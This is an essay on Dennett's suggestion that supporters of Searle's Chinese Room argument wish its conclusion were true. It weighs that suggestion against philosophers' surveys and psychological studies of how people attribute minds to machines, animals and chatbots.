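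The man in Searle's Chinese room could run Othello-GPT by hand. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the model's size as 25 million weights, so at one operation a second he would need about a year and seven months per move. A researcher could read the position of every disc from his scratch paper. If she altered the right numbers while he wasn't looking, he would go on to produce a move that was legal on the altered board. Searle would be right to say that the man still knows nothing about Othello, not even that he is playing a game. But the scratch paper holds an up-to-date record of the game, so the man's ignorance doesn't show that the room contains only squiggles and rules for exchanging them.

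## Dennett's explanation of the argument's appeal

Searle's critics have spent decades attacking the story of the man and the premise about syntax, but this has hardly troubled many people who agree with him. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), Dennett wrote that many of Searle's supporters were much surer of the conclusion than of the steps leading to it, so they treated objections to the steps as academic quibbling. He therefore began with the conclusion and left the premises until the end.

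Dennett suggested that people were so sure of Searle's conclusion perhaps partly "because they so intensely want it to be true". His evidence was the intensity of feeling with which lay people, scientists and philosophers embraced it. He found this intensity one of the few fascinating things about the debate, but he gave the subject only a couple of sentences before moving on to other explanations.

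Dennett's claim concerns only some of Searle's supporters, and it treats the wish as only part of the reason for their confidence. He had separate arguments that Searle was wrong and didn't offer this claim as one of them.

### What strong feeling is evidence of

People can be surer of a conclusion than of any argument for it without wishing the conclusion were true. Most of us are more confident that cruelty is wrong than that any philosopher has proved it, and would still believe it if someone found a flaw in the proof. Dennett's observation suggests that something other than Searle's argument convinced these supporters, but it doesn't identify what that was.

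Strong feeling is also weak evidence of a wish, because people get angry when somebody denies what they find obvious. A geographer may lose her temper with someone who insists that the earth is flat, although she doesn't care what shape it is. Searle thought the classical conception of AI was "pretty much obviously false" and rested on very simple mistakes. Anyone who agreed with him would probably find its defenders exasperating.

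Dennett had strong feelings about the argument too. In the 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he accused Searle of "trotting out" the same argument for fifteen years and ignoring his critics. He said he was dismayed to find that he had published seven criticisms of it himself. Searle called him "puzzlingly angry". If anger shows that a person wants his conclusion to be true, then Dennett wanted his to be true as well.

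### The claim people may have confused with Searle's

Dennett's second explanation doesn't involve wishes. He thought people might be confusing Searle's conclusion with a more defensible one that sounds much like it. Dennett labelled the two propositions with his own and Searle's initials. In slightly plainer words, they are:

- **(S)** No computer program by itself could ever produce what a human brain, with its particular causal powers, produces: mental states that are about something.
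- **(D)** No electronic digital computer could be programmed to produce what a human brain, with its particular causal powers, produces: control of the fast, intelligent behaviour of normal human beings.

(S) and (D) are both claims that brains do something computers can't, but they differ on what that is. A robot that ran on an electronic computer and got through life as well as any human would refute (D) but wouldn't affect (S), which isn't about behaviour.

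Suppose somebody writes a perfect program for a human mind, but every electronic computer runs it a thousand times too slowly for it to cross a road. Then (D) could be true even if (S) were false. Dennett compared this with the control software for the Reagan administration's planned missile defence. Nobody would call that project feasible if the right program could be written but would run too slowly to intercept any missiles.

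| | (S), Searle's claim | (D), the similar claim |
|---|---|---|
| What computers can't produce | States that are about something | Fast, intelligent behaviour |
| What the brain contributes | A power to produce intentionality | Probably speed |
| Effect of a computer-controlled robot that behaves like a person | None | Refutes it |

A reader in 1987 could easily have confused Searle's conclusion with the claim that computers would never be able to do what people do. She had watched computers fail at things that five-year-olds do easily, so that claim was a reasonable one, and Searle seemed to have proved it. But her evidence was about behaviour, and Searle's argument assumes that the computer behaves perfectly.

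Dennett also suspected a simpler confusion. People who hear that a program "by itself" can't think may agree because they picture a program on a shelf, when the dispute is about a machine running it. Later in the chapter he says that Searle's case really depends on "deep-seated intuitions most people have about consciousness". Most of his explanation of the argument's appeal concerns mistakes and intuitions that people could have without wanting anything in particular.

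### Why Dennett bet on neurons

Although Dennett defended strong AI, he argued for (D). He said he wasn't convinced it was true, but by the end of the chapter he called himself a supporter and offered to bet on it.

His argument starts with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A sceptic had objected that such beings couldn't have brains, because in two dimensions you can't wire even five things together without wires crossing. The sceptic was right that the wires must cross, since five things need ten connections and a flat diagram of five points has room for at most $3\times 5-6=9$ without a crossing. But signals can share a crossing if they take turns, like cars at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore be as richly connected as you like, if it had plenty of time.

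A creature in our world doesn't have that much time. Most computers of the 1980s did one thing at a time, and Dennett thought they would be too slow for tasks like recognising patterns and searching memory, however good their programs were. The brain does millions of things at once, so a machine that matched it would probably have to do the same.

Signals travel much faster in electronic circuits than along nerves, so a parallel electronic machine might still be faster than the brain. Dennett cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. The cost of computing at a given speed had fallen by a factor of 100,000 in 35 years, so another 35 years at that rate would close the gap. Sejnowski doubted that existing electronic technology could close it and thought that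 computers using light might be needed.

Dennett then suggested that even $10^{15}$ might be far too low. If each neuron uses its own molecules to compute, a chip would have to simulate a vast number of very fast processes in every cell, and might never keep up. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that the molecules' speed wouldn't help, because a molecule's result would still have to spread and grow into a nerve impulse, and this process is slow enough to cancel out all the time saved. Dennett conceded that his argument was "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn".

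Even so, Dennett said that if he ever saw something going about in the world with the quick wits of C3PO, the talkative robot in *Star Wars*, he would bet "a considerable sum" that an organic brain was controlling it, from inside or by remote control.

### How the bet looks in 2026

The 1987 extrapolation pointed to 2022, and it turned out to be quite good. Electronic AI chips now reach Sejnowski's figure at their peak speed. Dennett favoured neurons mainly because electronic hardware might be too slow, and that reason is now much weaker. Reaching the figure doesn't show that a chip matches a brain, since Sejnowski's estimate may be too low and a multiplication may do less than the operations he counted.

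Language models also now show part of the behaviour he had in mind. They answer difficult questions faster than a person could type the answers. In 1987, anyone who received a sensible page of prose about an unfamiliar problem within seconds would have been right to suspect a trick involving a hidden human, whereas today the speed would make them suspect a machine.

Dennett's bet, however, was about more than conversation. It was about guiding a body through life, "seeing, hearing, acting, talking, deciding, investigating". Good answers on a screen demonstrate the talking and some of the deciding. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is evidence about investigating, but those games don't advance until the player acts, so they don't test whether it could keep up with events in real time. Language models have refuted a narrower version of (D), which says that no electronic computer could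 hold an intelligent conversation at human speed. Refuting all of (D) would take a robot with C3PO's all-round competence.

The success of language models doesn't count against Dennett's view of the mind, because his defence of strong AI never depended on (D). But it does provide a test of his second explanation. If many people believed Searle's conclusion because they had confused it with a claim about what computers could do, their confidence should have fallen as computers did more. People who remain just as sure must have some other reason. The premise about syntax or the intuition that machines can't be conscious may have persuaded them, or they may want the conclusion to be true. Researchers could run this test only if they had asked the same people before and after language models became good.

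### What philosophers say about the room

Dennett made a stronger claim in The New York Review of Books in 1995. He wrote that the argument was amazingly popular with non-experts, although "just about everyone who knows anything about the field" had dismissed it long ago. He added that Searle himself had counted over a hundred published attacks on it. That number is hard to reconcile with Dennett's claim, since philosophers don't usually write so many attacks on an argument that all their colleagues have already dismissed.

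PhilPapers, an online philosophy index, surveyed philosophers in October and November 2020, and the results allow a rough check. Its *Survey questions* lists one item as "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. Only some of them saw this question, and about 1,030 gave an opinion on it.

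| Answer accepted or leaned towards | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't understand | 692 | 67% |
| Understands | 184 | 18% |
| Other | 154 | 15% |

The two main figures fall to 60% and 16% when the count includes those who skipped the question or didn't know enough about it. Many respondents had volunteered to answer extra questions, but the result was almost identical among those who got this one in their compulsory set.

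Dennett could object that most philosophers don't know the field. Specialists in the philosophy of cognitive science presumably do, and they were more likely to say that the room understands. Among respondents who chose one of the two main answers, about 40% of the specialists said so, compared with 19% of everyone else. But about 60% of those specialists still took what looks like Searle's side.

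The answer "doesn't understand" looks like Searle's side only because the question was about the room, not the argument. The wording leaves unclear whether "Chinese room" means the man or the whole system, so a philosopher who gives the systems reply could choose either answer or neither. The Churchlands would have had to choose "doesn't understand", since they agreed with Searle about the room but rejected his reasons.

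Even Dennett might have answered "doesn't understand." In *Fast Thinking* he imagined two machines running the same program, one a million times slower than the other, and wrote that we may call the fast one "literally a mind" and refuse to call the slow one that. A man who takes thousands of years to produce one token is a very slow machine, so Dennett could have given that answer and still consistently believed that Searle's argument was worthless.

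Another result suggests that many respondents combined answers in some such way. In the same survey, 33% favoured functionalism about consciousness, nearly twice the share who said that the room understands. Somewhat different groups answered the two questions, but unless the groups were very unlike each other, many functionalists must have declined to say that the room understands. Functionalists hold that what a state does determines what it is, so they could hardly have declined because they thought that what it does is irrelevant.

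The 67% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of philosophers who think Searle's argument works. Nearly all of those philosophers may think so, or only a few. If opinion in 1995 was similar to opinion in 2020, the survey does show that Dennett was wrong if he meant that the experts had dismissed Searle's verdict on the room. It can't settle whether they had dismissed the argument. For that, respondents would have to say separately whether the room understands, whether the argument is sound, and how sure they are of each. Their answers would also test Dennett's observation that people are surer of the conclusion than of the steps.

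The survey's timing limits what we can learn from it about language models. It took place two years before the release of ChatGPT. The previous round, in 2009, had no question about the Chinese Room, so there is no earlier figure to show whether philosophers' confidence was already changing.

### What people might be wishing for

*Fast Thinking* doesn't say what Searle's supporters want. The usual and natural interpretation is that they want humans to remain special, and that a machine that understood would take away something they value about being human.

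Turing had already described such a wish in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced his test. Among the nine objections to thinking machines that he listed was the "heads in the sand" objection, which says that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so let us hope and believe that they can't. Turing remarked that people seldom put it so openly, but he thought it affected most of those who considered the question. He wrote that we like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably necessarily superior, because then we can't lose our commanding position. He expected this feeling to be especially strong in intellectuals, since they value thinking more than other people do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't think the objection needed refuting and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

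Turing was more specific than Dennett. He said what people want and who should want it most, so his account can be tested. If he was right, people who take the most pride in their intellect should be the most reluctant to credit machines with thought, after controlling for how much they know about computers. Dennett's account predicts much less, because almost any strong feeling about machines would fit it.

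Turing also wrote thirty years before Searle, so the Chinese Room can't be what made people in 1950 unwilling to believe in thinking machines. Some people probably held Searle's conclusion before they heard his argument for it, which agrees with what Dennett noticed in 1987. But a wish isn't the only possible explanation. People in 1950 had never seen a machine that could hold a conversation, and that was a good reason to doubt that one ever would.

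Turing's explanation also conflates a hope with a fear. Someone who fears a burglary may persuade herself that her street is safe, but she may just as easily lie awake listening for footsteps. Fear of thinking machines could likewise lead some people to deny that machines think and others to see thought in every chatbot.

Dennett remarked that Searle's chief supporters included "modern-day Cartesians" such as John Eccles and Roland Puccetti, who thought, as Descartes had, that the mind is more than the brain. This embarrassed Searle, who considered himself a thorough materialist. The remark suggests a different wish, since people who believe in souls might well hope that no machine will turn out to do what they think a soul does.

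The 2020 survey gives this explanation some support. Dualists, who think consciousness is something more than physical, were less likely to say that the room understands. The correlation was $-0.35$ among 691 respondents, one of the stronger links in the survey, though it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the answers ($0.35^2\approx 0.12$). Specialists in the philosophy of religion were also somewhat less likely to say that the room understands.

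But dualists don't need a wish to reach that verdict. If the mind is something more than physical, then shuffling paper in a room is unlikely to produce a mind, and even a dualist who hated her own view would have to draw the same conclusion. We can't tell from the correlation between the two beliefs whether either comes from something the person wants.

### Searle's explanation of Dennett

Searle in turn offered a diagnosis of his opponents' views in The New York Review of Books in 1995, more careful than his early remark about ideology. By then the dispute had widened to consciousness, and Dennett had described it as one between two attitudes to intuitions. Dennett said that Searle treated some time-tested intuitions as bedrock, while he himself expected the mystery of consciousness to last until somebody showed that one of these "dead obvious" intuitions was false. Dennett warned readers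 that he was coming after some of their "most deeply cherished intuitions".

"Cherished" suggests that readers are attached to these intuitions as well as convinced by them, which is close to what Dennett had said about wishes in 1987. Searle answered that the disagreement wasn't about intuitions. An intuition is something a person feels inclined to believe, and he agreed that many turn out to be false. For instance, we feel that a pain is in the arm, and he thought neurobiology had refuted this. But if you pinch your forearm, he argued, the pain you feel exists, whatever anyone is inclined to believe about it.

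That may be a good answer about pain, but it doesn't defend the Chinese Room. Even if nobody can be wrong about being in pain, we can be wrong about whether a room full of paper understands Chinese, because we judge it from outside. Our verdict on the room is an intuition in Searle's sense, so it is reasonable to ask why people have it and whether they are attached to it.

Searle thought Dennett denied that conscious states exist because he assumed that science uses only objective methods and that nothing exists unless those methods can verify it. He argued that this reasoning fails because a back pain is an objective fact of medicine even though only the patient feels it. He traced the rest of Dennett's view to strong AI and to the behaviourism of Gilbert Ryle, who had taught Dennett at Oxford.

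This kind of explanation has an advantage over Dennett's. If Searle says that his opponent relies on two principles, the opponent can deny holding them, defend them, or show that they don't have the consequences Searle claims. It is much harder to answer someone who says you only believe something because you want to. Searle's diagnosis can still be wrong about Dennett, who would certainly have disputed that he denied consciousness. But readers can check it against what Dennett wrote, while they can't find out what Searle's supporters wished for by reading *Fast Thinking*.

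### Dennett on counterfeit people

Dennett's best-known response to language models was a warning. In "The Problem With Counterfeit People", an essay published in *The Atlantic* in May 2023, he argued that the law should forbid companies to make AI systems that pass for human beings, much as it forbids counterfeit money, because people would otherwise lose the ability to trust one another.

Dennett implied that the systems weren't real people when he called them counterfeit, but he wasn't agreeing with Searle. He had always held that the right program could give a machine a mind, and he could still deny that a particular chatbot was running such a program.

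Dennett thought that we naturally treat anything that seems to talk sensibly to us as a person, and that even experts find this almost impossible to resist. In 1987 he was struck by how badly people wanted machines not to understand, but in 2023 he worried that people would be too easily fooled by them. Both tendencies could exist, even in the same person, who might thank a chatbot for its sympathy and later insist that it understands nothing.

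## Evidence that wishes affect verdicts about machines

A person who thanks a chatbot for its sympathy and later insists that it understands nothing has given two verdicts on the same evidence. She may have wanted company the first time and wanted to feel superior the second, or she may have thanked it only out of politeness. An experimenter could test whether her wishes affect her verdict by changing what she stands to gain or lose from it while keeping her evidence about the chatbot the same.

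If a wish plays no part in a person's verdict that machines don't understand, the stakes shouldn't affect that verdict. If she says it because she knows little about machines, only information should change her mind. If she says it out of habit, she should say it just as readily when nothing depends on the answer. If Searle's premise about syntax has convinced her, she should keep her verdict until someone gives her a reason to doubt the premise.

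Very few studies meet this standard. Opinion surveys don't manipulate any variable, so they can show only which beliefs go together. Many experiments give people new information about machines along with a new reason to care, so either could explain a change in their verdicts.

### No experiment on the Chinese Room

No published experiment appears to have tested whether wishes affect people's verdict on the Chinese Room. Philosophers have long distrusted that verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block objected in 1980 that Searle's argument is only as strong as people's feeling that some things can't think. But he and later critics argued about whether to trust that feeling, not about what causes it.

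The experiment would be easy to run. Everyone would read the same description of the room and say whether anything in it understands Chinese. Paying some readers for a particular answer might only tempt them to lie, so it would be better to change something they care about but can't affect by answering. For instance, the experimenter could tell half of them that the law gives expensive rights to anything that understands a language, and that they will have to help pay for those rights. This information is no evidence about the room, so if those readers were less likely than the others to say that something in it understands Chinese, their wishes would probably be the reason.

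The closest experiments concern robots and companies. Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* describes one from 2010 in which Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery told people about a robot that could tell colours apart or avoid harmful stimuli. On a scale from 1 (clearly no) to 7 (clearly yes), people without philosophical training averaged 5.15 when asked whether the robot saw red and 2.54 when asked whether it felt pain. People with philosophical training averaged 3.48 for seeing red.

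The untrained participants didn't deny that the robot saw red, though someone determined to keep minds for humans might have. Critics objected that "seeing red" may only mean telling red from other colours, but the average rating was much the same when researchers asked whether the robot "experienced red". Philosophical training seems to have made people more reluctant to say that the robot saw red, perhaps because they had learned a theory about experience.

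People are also reluctant to attribute feelings to companies. In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate how natural sentences sounded, again from 1 to 7. "Acme Corporation intends to release a new product this January" scored 6.3, and "Acme Corporation experiences great joy" scored 3.7. A wish to stay special probably doesn't explain this, because people don't seem to lose anything if a corporation can feel joy. The wording may explain part of the difference, because Arico found in 2010 that such sentences sound more natural when they mention what the feeling is about, such as a court's ruling.

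Sytsma and Snater asked people in 2021 to imagine that scientists had made a perfect physical duplicate of them, including the brain. The average rating for whether the duplicate would feel pain when injured was 4.25 out of 7, close to the middle of the scale. Reuter points out that the researchers didn't also ask about physical features, so some participants may just have doubted that the copying would work. Still, if people are unsure even about a biological duplicate, some of their doubts about machines may have causes that aren't specific to machines.

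People's first reaction to a machine may be little more than habit. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* cites Levin and colleagues' argument that people at first distinguish sharply between humans and nonhumans as agents, and see them as more alike only after further thought, for example when a robot does something unexpected. That change fits habit better than a strong wish, since in Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people use further thought to find support for the conclusion they want.

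### What people prize about being human

Turing thought that people deny that machines can think because they like to believe humans are superior. The best-known experiments on a similar idea began when a computer program was beating the world's best players of the board game Go. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed how defensive people became and how often they brought up what AI still couldn't do.

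Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They classed ten as shared with AI, including using language, using logic and doing computations, and ten as distinctive of humans, including holding beliefs, having a sense of humour and feeling love. Two hundred people then rated how capable humans and AI were of each. The raters saw only small differences between humans and AI on the shared attributes and large ones on the distinctive attributes.

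In the main test, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and about 400 read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Both groups then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential than the other group did. Santoro and Monin called this the AI Effect. Their five studies had 5,111 participants, and in one of them just mentioning that AI was advancing produced the effect.

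The result is suggestive, but a person can show the AI Effect without wishing for anything. Someone who learns that some snakes give birth to live young may emphasize fur and milk more when explaining what makes an animal a mammal, even if she has no preference about how snakes reproduce. Similarly, people who have just read that machines use logic may interpret a question about what is essentially human as a question about what sets humans apart.

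Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would rate the shared attributes as less essential to being human, which would have been the clearest sign of moving the goalposts. But people who read about AI considered logic and language just as essential as before. Language is the attribute closest to the one in Searle's argument, so this part of the result offers Dennett little support. The list didn't include understanding, and in the main test nobody had to say whether machines had any of the attributes.

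One detail of the preliminary survey looks more like bias. The 200 participants rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, including doing computations and remembering things, at which computers had outperformed people for decades. Perhaps they wanted humans to win. Or they may have thought that being "capable" of computation includes knowing what it is for, a view similar to Searle's view of calculators. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't change what the participants wanted.

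In an article for SPSP, a professional society of personality and social psychologists, Santoro and Monin add that they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. They ask whether people who now use these models every day still feel threatened by news of AI advances. The effect may have faded with familiarity, or grown as machines got better at things on the distinctive list.

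In 2016 Francesco Ferrari, Maria Paola Paladino and Jolanda Jetten measured the threat more directly by showing people pictures of robots. People saw the robots that looked most human as the greatest threat to the difference between humans and machines. This supports Turing's assumption that people care about the difference. To support his conclusion, researchers would also have to show that people who feel threatened then credit the robots with less of a mind.

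Some evidence points the other way. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines show social and emotional abilities, people attribute more humanlike minds to them and then judge actual people, including employees, to be less human. People who mainly wanted to keep humans ranked above machines would be unlikely to react this way. The effect reversed when the machines also had abilities incompatible with being human: people contrasted the machines with humans and judged actual people to be more human.

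### Cows, and tools that nobody owes anything

The best evidence that people sometimes deny that something has a mind because admitting it would be inconvenient comes from research on meat. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Brock Bastian and three colleagues first found that people attribute fewer mental capacities to animals they consider suitable to eat. This alone proves little, since people may prefer to eat animals they already think are stupid.

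Their other two studies varied what was at stake. Meat eaters credited an animal with less of a mind when they read that it would be slaughtered than when they read about it grazing in a field. In the final study, people who had been thinking about where meat comes from expected to eat either meat or fruit a few minutes later. Those expecting meat credited food animals with less of a mind, which seems to have made them feel less bad. What people expect to eat is not evidence about animals' minds, so this comes close to the test that research on machines usually lacks.

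The comparison with machines has limits. Bastian and colleagues attribute their results to a conflict between liking meat and not wanting to harm things that have minds. Most people who ask a language model to rewrite an email have no such conflict, because they don't suspect that they might be hurting it. The capacities at issue also differ. A cow can suffer without understanding language, and a machine that understood Chinese might feel nothing, so someone who wants a clear conscience needs to deny that the machine feels and has less reason to deny that it understands.

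Regarding language models as mere tools is still convenient. A user who demands forty versions of a birthday poem owes a tool no apology, and a company that runs and deletes millions of copies of a model has far more to gain from owing them nothing. If convenience had a strong influence, the people who use language models most should be the most reluctant to attribute minds to them. *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) found the opposite in a sample of 300 Americans. More frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to it.

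That is a correlation with several possible explanations. Heavy users may have become fond of the model, been impressed by what it did, or used it more because they already found it humanlike. But the convenience of denying the model a mind clearly didn't outweigh all of these.

### Loneliness and the need to predict

People also attribute human qualities to things that don't have them, which psychologists call anthropomorphism. In 2007 Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three causes. One is that people's extensive knowledge of humans comes to mind when something looks or acts like one. The other two are motives, the need for company and the need to predict and control what is around us. Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, point out that on this theory anthropomorphism can depend on the person as well as on the robot.

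In 2008 the three psychologists and Scott Akalis tested the effect of needing company. They gave people a personality test and then told some of them, falsely, that it predicted a lonely future. Those people reported stronger belief in ghosts, God and other supernatural agents than people told to expect lasting relationships. The test gave them no new evidence about such agents, so their wishes seem to have affected their beliefs. In another of the studies, lonelier people saw more human qualities in gadgets such as an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner.

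The samples were small, but Jennifer Bartz and colleagues repeated the study in 2016 with many more people, and lonelier people again saw more human qualities in gadgets. Reminding people of somebody close to them reduced the tendency. This is better evidence that wishes affect how people see machines than anything in the AI Effect studies, though here the wish is to find a mind rather than to deny one. But calling an alarm clock sneaky is very different from concluding, after some thought, that a machine understands English.

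In 2010, Waytz, Epley, Cacioppo and others tested whether the need to predict things leads people to anthropomorphise them. People described unpredictable gadgets in more human terms than predictable ones, and they anthropomorphised a thing more when they had more incentive to master it. This motive differs from loneliness, because a person who wants to predict a gadget doesn't need it to have a mind. In Kunda's terms, it is closer to an accuracy goal than to a directional one. Treating the gadget as if it had intentions may be the best available way to predict it, and Dennett recommended doing so for anything complicated enough.

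### Loving a chatbot without believing in it

*She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) finds that users of products such as Replika and ChatGPT formed deep attachments to their chatbots while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. If loneliness made people believe in machine minds, users of companion chatbots should be the firmest believers, but many of these users wouldn't call the chatbot a person even though they had an obvious reason to want it to understand them.

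The wish may affect how they treat the chatbot more than what they conclude about it. People cry over characters in novels without believing the characters exist. *The Embodied Hijack* summarises a review of research on artificial agents, which also found that users consistently attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledged didn't have them, especially when the systems used language and responded to what the users did.

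Searle predicted that we would stop crediting a humanlike robot with a mind once we learned how it worked. *The Embodied Hijack* cites evidence that people go on perceiving a mind even when experimenters tell them the system is artificial. Searle could fairly reply that he was talking about what we would be justified in believing once we understood the mechanism, and that being told a system is artificial doesn't teach people much about its mechanism. But his prediction was too confident as a claim about what people actually do.

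Survey answers are hard to interpret because people can treat something as a mind without believing that it is one. A user who clicks "agree" beside "ChatGPT understands me" may be reporting a belief or describing how the conversation feels. Users also distinguish among mental states. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, separate "experience", such as emotions and consciousness, from "intelligence", such as reasoning and planning. The two kinds of attribution related differently to trust in a model's advice, so people weren't simply crediting a machine they liked with every mental state.

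### Money and reputations

Companies that sell language models profit when customers think the models are capable. In 2024 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that language models had "learned to understand human language", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nvidia sells the chips that most of these models run on, which is a reason to check his claim elsewhere, though he may well believe it.

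A company has much less to gain from claiming that its product feels than from claiming that it understands. Customers will pay more for software that understands their contracts, but not for software that might be unhappy. When the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, Google rejected the claim and dismissed him. A firm that sells companionship may have more to gain from such a claim, since its customers come back partly because the chatbot seems to care.

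Knowing that a company has commercial interests isn't enough to predict which side it will take. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, argued that companies shouldn't build AI that seems conscious. The same month, Anthropic allowed some of its Claude models to end abusive conversations, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. Both companies sell language models, and a cynic could find a profit motive for either position. But the cynic could have done the same if the companies had swapped positions, so the profit motive doesn't explain much about why each company took the position it did.

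Researchers have reputations at stake. In 1980, Searle named Herbert Simon as a believer in strong AI. A 2002 paper by Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt discussed three actual programs and concluded that computers do understand. Simon had spent his career on such programs. Roger Schank, whose restaurant stories gave Searle his example, had as much reason to defend them, but by 2015 he was saying that no computer can "understand when you tell it something".

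Critics have careers at stake too, since a scholar known for saying that language models understand nothing will lose some invitations if the models turn out to understand a good deal. Searle defended his Chinese room argument for decades. Such stakes have probably affected some critics' judgement. Nobody seems to have measured how much, but one could start by asking researchers for their opinions before and after they join or leave a company that sells models.

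### What the public and researchers answer

In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Julian Michael and colleagues asked language researchers whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. All of them worked in the field and presumably wanted it to look successful, so this shared interest can't explain why they disagreed. Some of the disagreement may come from the phrase "non-trivial sense", which each respondent could interpret differently.

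The public seems more willing to attribute minds to the models, but the numbers depend heavily on the question. Colombatto and Fleming asked their 300 participants to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a 100-point scale, and about two thirds rated it above the lowest point, including people who chose 2 out of caution. When the Sentience Institute asked Americans in 2023 whether any existing AI was sentient, only about a fifth said yes.

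A later survey put the same questions to both groups. Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public in 2024 how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates. They published the results in 2025 as *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. The median answers were:

| AI with subjective experience will exist | AI researchers | US public |
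|---|---|---|
| By 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The public gave slightly higher chances than the researchers did that systems would have experience in the near future, but was also readier to say that it would never happen. No single wish fits both answers well. The researchers thought that existing systems almost certainly had no experience and that systems later in the century probably would. Someone judging by what the systems could do would say roughly the same, and so would someone who hoped to build a system with experience and knew that she hadn't yet.

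Philosophers drew a similar distinction between present and future machines. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports which groups participants in the 2020 PhilPapers survey thought have some conscious members. Only 3.4% accepted or leaned towards including current AI systems, and 82.4% rejected them. For future AI systems, 39.2% were in favour and 26.8% against. A smaller share, 34.5%, favoured including flies.

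All of these surveys except the 2022 one asked about consciousness or experience, so they are more relevant to the later version of Searle's conclusion than to the original. All the surveys predate the models of 2025 and 2026. If people's opinions of the models have risen with the models' abilities since then, that would be some evidence that people respond to what the machines do, although companies have also spent a great deal on persuading them.

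### Personality, religion and views of the mind

David Yaden and Derek Anderson studied whether philosophers' views are related to their temperament. They gave 314 philosophers, most of them professors, questions from the PhilPapers survey along with measures of personality, well-being and much else. Daily Nous' *What Predicts Professional Philosophers' Views?* summarises the study. A group of beliefs that included belief in God, libertarian free will and a nonphysical mind was largely unrelated to personality or well-being.

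The summary of the remaining results is not quite consistent. It reports that none of the five standard personality traits was associated with specific views, but also lists agreeable philosophers as more likely to believe in God and conscientious ones as more likely to think that zombies are possible. Any such links are probably weak. The links with politics were clearer. Philosophers further to the right were more likely to believe in God and to reject physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical. Physicalists reported more interest in numbers.

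Philosophers who denied free will were less satisfied with their lives and more depressed or anxious, but the correlation doesn't show which came first. Perhaps gloomy people find the view convincing, or perhaps holding it makes them gloomy, as a reader of Daily Nous suggested. Either way, they don't seem to believe it because it makes them feel better.

Religion is the most plausible source of a wish for machines not to have minds, and dualists were less likely to say that the Chinese Room understands. But there aren't enough dualists to account for the majority who agreed with Searle that it doesn't. In the PhilPapers survey, 67.1% said that the room doesn't understand, while 32.1% rejected physicalism and 18.9% believed in God. Even if all the nonphysicalists had agreed with Searle, they would have made up less than half of those who did. These figures come from partly different sets of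 respondents, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

Religious belief can also make someone more willing to see a mind in a machine. Lemoine, an engineer and priest, said his opinion of LaMDA was based on his religious beliefs.

### Dennett's guess about Searle's supporters

The research makes it plausible that the wish Dennett suspected exists and could affect verdicts. Motives bias reasoning, people feel that humanlike robots threaten something they value, and meat eaters deny minds to animals when it suits them. But nobody has shown that a person's verdict on the Chinese Room, or even on whether a language model understands, changes when she has more to lose but the evidence stays the same.

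The PhilPapers figures also count against a strong version of the guess, in which Searle's supporters want no machine ever to have a mind. Even if all of the 26.8% who rejected consciousness in future AI also said that the Chinese Room doesn't understand, about 40% of respondents would have sided with Searle about the room without rejecting conscious machines. That is three in five of those who sided with him. Again, the two questions had only partly the same respondents, and some of them were undecided. But most philosophers who agree with Searle about the room don't seem to be defending the human mind against all machines. They may, like Searle, object only to the idea that a program would be enough for a mind.

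A weaker version of Dennett's guess could still be true. Some of the supporters he had met, especially the dualists he named, may have been attached to the conclusion, which would help explain why objections to the premises didn't move them. His guess was about how intensely people held the view, which a survey that counts answers doesn't measure. It was also about people who had read Searle by 1987. Nobody asked them at the time what they hoped was true, so an experiment now could test the guess only on later readers, who have grown up with machines that can converse.

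## How to separate the wish from the argument

If somebody ran the missing experiment and found that people with more to lose are more willing to say that nothing in the Chinese Room understands Chinese, that wouldn't change whether Searle's premises are true. But it might give us less reason to trust people who say they can simply see that the premises are true.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the belief is true. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives an imaginary example in which Sigmund Freud tells a patient that her reasons for believing in God must be faulty because she needs a strong father figure. Her need may explain why she believes, but it doesn't show that her reasons are bad.

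In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) uses a cat on a mat to explain the mistake of judging a belief's truth by its origin. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true, whether the believer saw the cat, imagined it or had a blow to the head. Likewise, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whatever its author hoped.

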